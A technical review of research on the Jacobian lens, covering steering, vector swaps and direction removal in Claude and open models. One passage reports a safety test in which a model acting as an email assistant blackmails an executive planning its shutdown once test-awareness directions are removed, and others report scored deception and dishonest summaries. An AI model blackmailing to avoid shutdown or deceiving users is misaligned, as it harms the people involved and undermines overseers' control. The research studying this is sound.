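The tuned lens behaves this way because it is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the layers, its linear part barely differs from the identity. Its advantage over the logit lens there comes from a constant that it adds to every state, so it makes much the same guess for any input. Through most of the network, the tuned lens agrees best of the three lenses with the model's next-token probabilities, as it is trained to, and the J-lens agrees worst. Gurnee and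 colleagues regard the J-lens's low agreement as a merit. Their prompts favor a lens built to find unspoken steps, but the causal comparison matters more for steering, and the J-lens led there too. Removing a word's J-lens direction on two-fact questions changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

The ranking is less clear in GPT-2 medium, a small model, where the logit lens matched the model's next-token predictions better than the J-lens did. *Anthropic's J-Lens* traces this to a few directions that the matrix amplifies about ten times more than the rest, which favors punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix, giving J + λI, removed the problem, and at layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294 against 0.275 for the logit lens. λI alone is the logit lens, so the corrected lens blends the two methods.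 The post calls its samples small, and next-token agreement is the measure on which the J-lens also trails in Claude.

The three lenses also give different vectors. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to the output rows for the same words. Their average cosine similarity with those rows rises from near zero to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers. This fits the tool-calling results on much smaller models, where steering along output rows had no effect in early layers, had some effect in the middle, and gave full control at the end.

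### What the average keeps

A single Jacobian describes one piece of text. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across texts to capture the model's general tendency to say a word, separate from how the word is used in one prompt. But these matrices can be very different, so their average may not be sensible to use.

The average Jacobian gives an exact first-order result when the same vector δ is added at every position of many texts. The total change in a token's score, averaged over the texts, is then the number of positions times v(t) · δ. Murphy and Brostow derive this from the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it holds however much the individual Jacobians vary. But it assumes that δ is small, and in their steering tests the added vector is as long as a typical hidden state.

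But an average can also hide a strong effect. Suppose the toy model's later layers rotate vectors 90 degrees to the left in half of all texts and 90 degrees to the right in the other half. The two matrices average to zero, so the J-lens vectors are all zero, even though every push has a full-sized effect in every text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. They compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models and found that the two look quite different, so they ask what the averaging selects. For a push along a unit vector x, they split the size of the average response into three factors:

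|Jx| = a(x) · ρ_τ(x) · ρ_c(x)

The first factor, a, is the typical size of the response across all texts and all distances between the changed position and the affected one. The lag coherence ρ_τ and the context coherence ρ_c both lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the response stays the same from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is high if the response is the same in different texts. In the toy model with two kinds of text, ρ_c is zero and the direction disappears.

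According to this account, the lens favors concepts that act the same way over many tokens and in many settings, such as a document's topic. It tends to miss information that changes from word to word, such as part of speech, and concepts whose effect depends on a rule stated earlier in the text. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that declares it "opposite day". A direction can also score high on all three factors while accounting for very little of the variation in hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues' J-space is the set of points that can be built from a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. Ostrow and colleagues say that directions of this kind are the reason J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation.

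Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with three hidden quantities, each moving around a small ring. The tokens revealed these quantities only some of the time, so a model had to keep track of them to predict the next token. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on this task and checked whether the average Jacobian's strongest directions matched the hidden quantities in the predicted order.

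When the quantities differed in how long they persisted, the order was right in every run. When they differed in how fast they rotated (rotation lowers lag coherence), the order was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. When they differed in context coherence, the order was right but the results were noisier, and the transformer treated the least consistent quantity far more consistently across contexts than the theory predicted.

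These are small models on a task designed to have exactly the properties in the theory. Ostrow and colleagues also ranked the matrix's strongest directions, whereas each word's J-lens vector mixes many directions, weighting each by how well its output matches the word's output row. The theory suggests that weighting the distances between tokens by a wave, instead of equally, gives lenses tuned to faster-changing information, and Ostrow and colleagues showed this working on the same artificial task.

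*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses a separate matrix for each prompt, unlike the J-lens. In open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Golden freezes the attention weights, the scale factors in the normalization steps and the gates in the feed-forward networks, which makes the rest of the computation linear. Multiplying the Jacobian of this linear computation by the prompt's input embeddings reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly, which the J-lens does not do for individual prompts.

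But the matrix applies only to one prompt, because changing a word changes all the frozen quantities. The matrix shows how the prediction adds up from its parts, but it can incorrectly predict the effect of changing the activations, since that would also change the attention weights, which the matrix holds fixed. Finding one vector for "dog" that works in most texts requires some kind of average.

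### Words of more than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a word that the tokenizer splits. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and "blackmail" only as "black". A reader who knows the context can guess the rest of the word, but steering along the vector for "black" pushes the model toward the color as much as toward the crime. The vector for "bank", like its output row, also covers both the river and the money meanings.

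The obvious fix fails because the chance of writing a whole word depends on having written its first tokens, so there is no single score at the last layer to differentiate. Gurnee and colleagues offer a substitute that they call the template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of the passages for each word and computed

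Σ⁻¹(μ(w) − μ)

where μ(w) is the average for word w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. In practice they add a small constant to Σ before inverting it.

On 126 two-fact questions whose missing link was one to four tokens long, the J-lens succeeded much less often as the link grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The two were close on single-token links. But the template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the link in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues also trained two more models to propose phrases that nobody has listed in advance, which takes much more compute.

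### Reading directions and pushing directions

The dot product of a word's J-lens vector with a change to the hidden state predicts how much that change will raise the word's score. Experimenters also steer by adding the vector itself to the hidden state. This is reasonable if the aim is the largest gain for a change of a given length, but a different vector might raise the score with fewer side effects.

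The J-lens vector for a word can differ from the vector that the later layers map onto that word's row, even in two dimensions. Suppose that the later layers leave the first coordinate alone and triple the second, so that J = [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. The J-lens vector for "puppy" is (0.8, 1.8), and a push of length one along it raises "puppy" by 1.97 and "dog" by 0.41 while lowering "car" by 2.74. The vector that the later layers map onto the puppy row is (0.8, 0.2), and a push of length one along it raises "puppy" by only 1.21 and "dog" by 0.97. The J-lens vector raises "puppy" more because it puts more weight on the second coordinate, which the later layers amplify, and this also explains its different effects on the other words.

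*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) works out the general version of this problem at the last layer. It distinguishes two vectors for a concept. A reading vector, built from differences between output rows, gives the concept's odds as a dot product with the hidden state. Adding a steering vector to the hidden state changes those odds without affecting unrelated concepts.

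In the toy model, the reading vector (1, 1) is the difference between the rows for "dog" and "car". Its dot product with a state measures how much the state favors "dog" over "car". But adding it to the state raises "puppy" more than "dog", as the last section showed, so it also shifts the balance between those two words. Adding (3, 1) instead raises "dog" and "puppy" by 3 each and lowers "car" by 1, which leaves the balance between "dog" and "puppy" unchanged. This steering vector is 27 degrees from the reading vector.

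The reading vector would do both jobs if unrelated concepts had perpendicular reading vectors. Nothing in training ensures this under the ordinary dot product. One can stretch the hidden states along some direction and shrink the output rows to match, and the model's probabilities will stay the same while the angles between rows change. (What this means for comparing models is a separate matter.)

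Park and colleagues therefore define a different inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular and a concept's steering and reading vectors coincide. In ordinary coordinates, the steering vector is the reading vector multiplied by the inverse covariance of the output rows over the vocabulary. In Llama 2, they found that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, and that the steering vectors shifted the intended concept with little effect on others.

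Their result concerns the last layer, but Murphy and Brostow cite it when they describe J-lens vectors as functions that act on hidden states, which are reading vectors in Park's sense. At earlier layers, the template lens suggests what the matching steering vector might be. Gurnee and colleagues justify the template formula with a theorem known as Stein's lemma. If hidden states follow a bell curve in every direction, the average slope of a word's probability is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ(w) − μ), so the J-lens vector should be roughly that too. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives

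μ(w) − μ ≈ Σv(w), up to a constant factor

On this reasoning, the difference between average states is the J-lens vector with each direction weighted by how much real hidden states vary along it. That may be part of why the mean differences in the tool-calling study steered well in the middle layers, where a push toward states the model often produces is more likely to have its usual effect. Ostrow and colleagues object that the lemma's premise is false for transformers, whose hidden states have heavy tails and a few entries far larger than the rest. If they are right, the relation is a rough guide at best, and experiments are needed to tell whether the uncorrected J-lens vector works for steering.

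## Adding, swapping and removing word directions in Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues tested steering with J-lens vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Adding a J-lens vector raises its word's score by design, so successful steering might show only that the model has become more likely to say the word. Some of the experiments rule this out better than others.

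### Three ways to edit a hidden state

The simplest edit is ordinary steering, where a negative α pushes away from the word:

h ← h + αv(t)

To remove the word's direction, the experimenter subtracts the state's component along it:

h ← h − (h · v(t) / |v(t)|²) v(t)

The coordinate swap replaces a source word s with a target word t. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are v(s) and v(t). The amounts of the two vectors in the state are

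c = V†h

where V†, the pseudoinverse of V, finds the two amounts whose combination comes closest to h. If σ exchanges the two entries of c, the edit is

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, suppose the vector for "spider" is v(s) = (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is v(t) = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is h = (2, 0.5, 1). Only the ant vector has a nonzero second entry, so its amount is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This adds 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375 to the first entry, which leaves 1.625 for the spider vector, so c = (1.625, 0.625). Swapping the amounts gives 0.625 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.625 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.6, 1.3, 0). Both vectors are zero in the third entry, so it stays at 1 and the new state is (1.6, 1.3, 1).

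The dot products of h with the two vectors, 2 and 1.6, would overstate the amounts because the vectors overlap. The overlap also means that removing the spider direction from h affects more than "spider", even if that is all the experimenter meant to remove. The removal leaves (0, 0.5, 1), and the state's dot product with the ant vector falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

Multiplying out the formula shows that the swap adds

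(c(s) − c(t)) (v(t) − v(s))

to the state. So a swap is a form of steering along the difference between two words, with a strength that depends on the state. If the state contains equal amounts of both vectors, the swap does nothing. A swap that changes the model's answer therefore suggests that the state contained more of the source than of the target, which steering with a freely chosen α cannot show. In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues double the change. In the example this gives (1.2, 2.1, 1), where the amount of "spider" is negative.

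The swaps usually cover every token position over a band of layers. Exchanging the amounts of the same two word directions twice restores the original state, so the edit can't be repeated at each layer. The swaps are described as clamped, which presumably means that the amounts are held at their exchanged values throughout the band. They are mostly made between 38% and 92% relative depth. Before this range, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise, and after it they mostly show the next token.

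### Naming a different item

One prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout, and the model answered "Soccer". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the soccer and rugby vectors, it answered "Rugby". They ran the same test on 14 categories, using target items outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

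This is unsurprising, because the model is about to name an item and the swap raises the score of another item's name. The researchers therefore checked whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. To get a vector for each concept, they took the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They split this concept vector into a J-space component (a combination of 16 J-lens vectors) and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

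They rescaled all the edits to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space components brought the target into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. Even that 5% might depend on J-lens directions, if later layers turn the remainder back into them. To test this, the researchers recorded the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors in an unedited run, then kept them at those amounts at every position and layer of the edited run. Under this constraint, swapping the remainders never brought the target into the top five.

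The comparison favors the J-space component in two ways. First, a component with 6 to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so giving every edit the same size stretches it nearly four times as much as the remainder. Second, the remainder overlaps little with the J-lens vectors that make up the component. These normally include the vector for the word itself, so the linear formula predicts that adding the remainder will barely raise the word's score. The remainder may well contain information about rugby without making the model more likely to say "rugby". The result of the tool-calling study also depended on stretching a small component.

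### Reporting an injected concept

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the push well before the word it was meant to affect. The prompt told the model that researchers might have implanted a thought in its hidden states, and asked it to report what it detected. The team wrote the beginning of the reply, including the claim that the model had detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without the push, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word also ranked high in the J-lens readout at the comma after "If so", earlier in the prompt.

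They then added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials. It wrote "lightning" only at the point in the reply where it had to name the thought. A constant bonus for "lightning" at every token of the reply would not produce this timing.

Since the edit was in the user's message, attention had to carry its effect to the reply. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the attention heads whose weights transmit J-lens directions most strongly and with the least distortion. Turning off the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while turning off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The J-space component of a concept vector also worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector in this test. The rest of the concept vector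 rarely worked, even at several times the strength, and had almost no effect under clamping.

The test adapts an experiment by Lindsey (2025), in which Claude models had to say whether anyone had injected a thought. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that every trial in that experiment was either normal or steered, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. They added trials in which only the prompt promoted a concept, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but they also labeled many of the new trials as injections. When the models had a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

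This criticism applies to claims that models detect interventions. The Gurnee version does not measure detection, because the researchers supply the claim of detection themselves. It shows that a direction added in one place can determine a word that the model writes later, but not that the model can tell an injected concept from one suggested by the text. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives a reason to expect the model to confuse the two. When the model copied an unrelated sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to bring that concept to the top of the J-lens readout in most trials. Singh and colleagues used ordinary steering vectors on open models, so their results do not directly test the J-lens findings.

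### Changing a step that the model never writes

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test of whether steering does more than promote a word. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping the spider and ant vectors changes the model's top answer to "6". If the swap only promoted the word "ant", the model would have answered "ant".

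Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, which chain two facts, and picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original intermediate step. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

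The paper also gives examples that do not depend on recalling facts:

- After "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line of the couplet with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After a swap of "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.
- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English "big" and "bigger". After a swap of those two for "long" and "longer", it answered with the Chinese word for "long".
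- In a choice between A and B, the model had last picked A. If the prompt said that the outcome had made it happy, the readout showed words like "repeat" and the model chose A again. If the outcome had made it sad, the readout showed words like "switch" and it chose B. Exchanging these directions between the two prompts reversed both choices.

To see whether J-lens directions matter more here than other directions for the same concept, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate step without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same step in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all steps. The J-space component of these vectors, now combining up to 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. The table compares the results on 90 two-hop questions with those from the naming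 test.

| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: target in top 5 | Two-hop question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens amounts clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder does much better on two-hop questions than on naming, so later layers can partly use it. Clamping removes most of its effect, which suggests that those layers first turn it into J-lens directions. The J-space result is harder to explain by how the vectors are defined on two-hop questions, because the model has to use the concept to reach another word. But a swap can also succeed without the model using the concept this way, if the vectors for the concept and the answer are related.

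### Whether the swap also brings in the answer

The ant vector might contain some push toward "6", for example. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a more plausible case involving countries. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for "French" with one for "capital city" to get "Paris", without looking up the capital of France. The row for "Paris" in the output matrix would then be close to the row for "France" plus a direction for capitals.

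Suppose that this holds exactly, and that it holds for J-lens vectors and for China too. Then

v(Beijing) − v(Paris) = v(China) − v(France)

Swapping France for China adds a multiple of v(China) − v(France). If this difference equals v(Beijing) − v(Paris), the swap also raises "Beijing" relative to "Paris", so the model would change its answer even if it never used the country as an intermediate step.

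This explanation also makes a prediction about depth. If the vectors all have the same length, a swap is a mirror reflection of the state. It depends only on the difference between the two vectors:

h ← h − 2 (h · d / |d|²) d, with d = v(t) − v(s)

Since the differences are equal, swapping France for China would be the same edit as swapping Paris for Beijing, so the two swaps should work equally well at every layer.

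Gurnee and colleagues applied each kind of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The reviewer concludes that this rules out both the shared "French" direction and the simpler possibility that the vectors for France and Paris happen to be similar. An exact linear relation is hard to reconcile with a gap this large, but a partial relation could still contribute, particularly on easy questions about countries, since the 17% is a median over successful trials in one model. In the reviewer's own tests on the open model Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts.

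Multi-step arithmetic gives more evidence that the model computes in separate steps. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 ranks first at about 71% depth, 42 follows roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 ranks first only in the last layers. To check this order, the researchers replaced parts of the hidden states and found that each value affected the answer at the depth where the lens showed it. The reviewer notes that this result also holds for vectors computed without the lens, from average differences between hidden states, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of the Jacobian.

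### One swap for many questions

If later layers use the vector for "France" as the name of a country, the same edit should change the answers to many questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 16 question templates, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. Three of the country templates were questions about the capital, language and continent. The researchers applied the same swap whatever the question, with 12 source-target pairs per template.

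The answer that fits the target ranked first in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. Results varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps of months sometimes worked, and swaps of animals rarely did. After most failures, the model still gave the original answer, and the target's answer was often further down the ranking.

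Swaps worked better when the state already had a higher cosine similarity to the source word's vector. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest. The swap formula partly explains this, because the size of the edit depends on the difference between the amounts of the two words' vectors in the state. If the state contains little of the vectors for "three" and "five", swapping them changes little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either that the model does not use these directions for small numbers, or that it represents small numbers along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors of single tokens.

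The 42 successes out of 48 with countries are weaker evidence than they seem. A shared "French" direction is most plausible for capitals and languages, and it could change the answers to several questions. The tests of spiders' legs and rhymes are harder to explain this way, but there are fewer of them.

Swaps can also fail when the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not change the model's answer about a composer's nationality. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven using template-lens vectors, which represent whole words, changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Across 112 word pairs, J-lens swaps worked much less often for multi-token words than for single-token words, while template-lens swaps worked about equally well for both.

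### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

To test whether steering along a word's direction only makes the model more likely to say that word, whatever the task, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" became "Bonjour". Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to these questions in nearly every trial.

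But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, although the swap should have made the surrounding language seem French. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there does not show that the model uses it. However, the edit covered only the question, and the hidden states of the passage were still those of a Spanish text. The model could have used them to write the continuation.

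A second test applied the swap at every position. The model read text with line breaks at a regular width, and the swap exchanged counts in the forties for counts in the sixties. Asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it. Asked for the first letter of the count, its answer changed from "F" to "S", as in "forty" and "sixty". Since this answer was a letter, it is further evidence that the swap does more than make the model say a different number.

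When the model continued the text, the swap did not change where it broke the lines. Numbers were almost absent from the J-lens readouts in that case, so the swap had little to exchange. The result shows that the model can count characters without using these directions, but a strong push along them might still have an effect.

Gurnee and colleagues think this pattern resembles the one described by global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it.

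### Removing word directions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether removing a word's direction always makes the word less likely, as it should if the direction only served to produce the word. They used 63 items, each with a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. They removed the vector for the implied answer, here "France", at early or late layers of the band.

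Removing the "France" direction between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France", both when it was supposed to name the country and when it was supposed to avoid the word. Removing the direction between 38% and 54% depth hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction of another concept from the same category had a smaller effect. The early direction therefore seems to help the model recognize the word it must avoid, which is hard to explain if the direction only raises the word's score.

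The researchers also removed the directions of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, throughout a band of layers. They kept the directions for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply stop the model from giving the answer. Widening the band reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction changed much less often. Where it did change, the edited model still wrote fluently but lost track of things like the topic of a clinical paper.

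The edit's effects varied across 14 tasks. Even with the widest band, scores stayed at or near normal on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. Scores on translation, summarization, trivia questions and sonnet writing fell well below those of the unedited Haiku 4.5. The edit hurt performance on school math problems less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

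Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning depends on these directions while more automatic processing does not. Task format may also explain part of the difference. In many of the tasks where performance held up, the answer was a choice among options or was already in the prompt. In the tasks where performance dropped, the model had to produce the right words itself. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens protects the next word, but not words that the model needs a few sentences later.

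### Experiments that score longer texts

Steering may affect only what the model says, and this is hardest to rule out when the model writes a long text. In one safety test for blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial scenarios, including "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and sampled 30 replies to each of six versions of the prompt.

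The edit reduced the share of replies that explicitly called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. The model never attempted blackmail without the edit, but did so in 13 of 180 replies with it. In most replies with the edit, it still refused blackmail on ethical grounds. The researchers conclude that the model's recognition of the test is one cause of its good behavior.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers the simpler explanation that the edit may just prevent the model from writing words like "test" and "scenario", and that the model may reason differently if it hasn't written that it is being tested. If so, removing those words from its vocabulary might have a similar effect.

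The reviewer still expects some effect beyond the words, because the unedited model did not attempt blackmail even in the roughly 52 replies that never mentioned a test. If each of these had a 7% chance of blackmail, as in the edited run, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This assumes that the replies are independent, which is doubtful with only six prompts, and that they are otherwise comparable with the edited ones.

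The same doubt applies to an experiment on descriptions of experience. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions between 38% and 54% depth made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe their experiences in more mechanical language. Other edits of the same size had little effect. Before the edit, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words in 58% of the positions and layers checked. Removing the directions for words like "thinking" and "feeling" would make those words rarer even if the directions had no other role.

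A third experiment used a better comparison. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it on tasks where nobody asked. In one test, the model summarized work in which an agent had invented a software bug and presented it as real. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25, so the removal does not make every model less honest.

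In a second test, the model played a role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. The training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 related directions raised it to 0.23. But this time removing them also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Neither test fully separates the model's reasoning from its choice of words, because words like "honestly" and "truth" may help it write an honest answer. Banning the same words from the output while leaving the hidden states unchanged would help separate the two.

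## The same experiments on open models

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so other researchers have repeated the experiments on models with public weights. In nearly every open model they have tried, pushing strongly along a word's J-lens vector makes the model favor that word. Swapping an unspoken step for another gives mixed results. Some edits changed only certain answers in Claude, but similar edits changed much more in some small models.

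### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes fitting a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an Alibaba model with 64 layers. The reviewer, with whom Anthropic had shared a draft of its paper, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted the lens on 25 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Earlier tests on Claude suggest that 25 passages are enough. The lens targets the second-to-last layer and skips the first four positions, where hidden states have unusually large norms.

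Two of the simpler experiments worked, though less well than in Claude. When the model had to name an item from a category, swapping the item's vector for another's had a weak effect in the intended direction. Telling the model to think of a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence was moderately successful at making the concept appear in the readout.

To compare lenses, the team wrote new prompts that suited Qwen's abilities. They measured how high the lens ranked the unspoken step in readouts, and how much a swap raised the probability of the answer that fits the replacement. They also read and swapped three other directions: the Chinese word for the step, the final answer, and the logit-lens direction for the English word.

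The multilingual results held up for both reading and swapping, and so did the results on misspelled words. Scores on word associations were poor, but the reviewer counts this test as a success because the questions were open-ended, only one answer counted as correct, and the readouts contained other relevant words. The experiments on rhyming couplets and multi-step arithmetic did not replicate. The reviewer suggests that either the team made a mistake or Qwen is worse at these tasks than Claude.

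On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer directly always worked better. The reviewer thinks this is because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be linearly related. Swapping the countries would then be a weaker way of swapping the capitals, so the experiment gives little evidence that Qwen uses "France" as a step on these questions.

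The team also fitted a lens to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, using only four passages. This took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and the lens "seemed to do reasonably" on the same tests. The reviewer says the team did little checking, so this run is mainly evidence that fitting a lens to a very large model takes a manageable amount of compute.

One of the team's experiments has no counterpart in the Claude paper. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, so its J-lens has vectors for ideas that take several words in English. Four such tokens, which mean roughly "what does it mean" or "this sentence", ranked high after ambiguous text, such as crossword clues, puns, and a line break showing that a sentence belongs to a poem.

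The team pushed the hidden states away from these four vectors at punctuation marks and at the formatting tokens before the reply. For each prompt, they used the largest strength that left the output coherent. They sampled 50 replies to each of six prompts, and a language model judged whether each reply showed recognition of the kind of text. The unsteered model explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". In one steered reply, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast, and in another, it continued a rhyming poem without rhymes.

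Pushing at a single position did not work, and removing the four directions had little effect. The reviewer calls the results preliminary because a push near the limit of coherence could make a model miss a pun simply by impairing it.

### Pushing toward a word in 19 models

Murphy and Brostow tested steering on far more models, because they needed to know whether J-lens vectors work within a model before moving them between models. They used 19 models from the Pythia, Qwen 3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, without further training to follow instructions. Most of the lenses were made from 256 passages of Wikipedia text.

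For each of 300 words, Murphy and Brostow added the word's J-lens vector at 53% depth, at every position from 16 onward in 16 new passages, and then compared the scores of 1,500 candidate words. In 18 of the 19 models, the steered word ranked first for 92 to 100% of the 300 words. In Qwen3-8B, it ranked first for only 52%, but this rose to 98.7% when they steered at 73% depth instead. Testing Qwen3-8B only at its middle layer would therefore have understated how well steering works in that model.

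They also checked the side effects. Steering toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and the J-lens predicts by how much. To first order, the change in the score of word t after a push toward word s is proportional to

v(t) · v(s) / |v(s)|

Steering toward some words shifts all scores more than steering toward others, and some words' scores respond more to any push. Murphy and Brostow subtracted both averages and compared what remained with the formula. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across the 19 models, compared with at most 0.04 when they shuffled the words. The formula assumes a small push and these pushes were large, so the high correlation is a good sign for the lens.

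This test is easier than a two-hop swap. The experimenters add a vector as long as a typical hidden state at 112 positions per passage. The target word has to score higher than only 1,499 others, not a full vocabulary, and all the words are common ones that are single tokens in all five tokenizers. The high rates show that the later layers of these models turn J-lens vectors into scores for the right words. A two-hop swap succeeds only if the model also uses the word to arrive at a different word.

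### One token at a time in Gemma 3 4B

Many replications don't need to fit their own lens, because Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers fitted J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used a published lens for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. It edited the hidden state of one token at one layer, while Gurnee and colleagues usually edited every position over a band of layers.

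The experiments used prompts with five worked examples followed by a line such as "Q: France / A:", which the model completes with "Paris". To make the model say "Tokyo" directly, they added a vector for "Tokyo" to the hidden state at the last token, scaled to the same length as the state. Adding output rows put the chosen word first for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task. J-lens vectors reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30. At the layers where output rows did best, J-lens vectors succeeded on 0 to 7% of items.

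This seems to contradict the earlier tool-calling study, in which output rows steered Gemma 3 4B poorly until about 70% depth. Much of the difference is probably due to steering strength, because the steering vectors in that study likely had a much smaller norm than the hidden states.

This also seems to contradict the success of J-lens vectors at 53% depth in Murphy and Brostow's models, but there the push covered most of the passage. In a passage of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions in the average Jacobian link a token to itself, though the effect within such a pair is often larger. The J-lens vector is therefore a compromise that largely reflects what later tokens will pick up from a state. That part of the vector doesn't help when an experiment edits only the last token and checks only the next word. The output row works better in that case because each layer adds to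 the state, so the row reaches the end nearly unchanged.

For edits at the earlier token "France", the ranking was reversed. Zahedi and colleagues removed the state's component along the old word's direction and added s times as much along the new word's:

h ← h − (h · d(old)) d(old) + s |h · d(old)| d(new)

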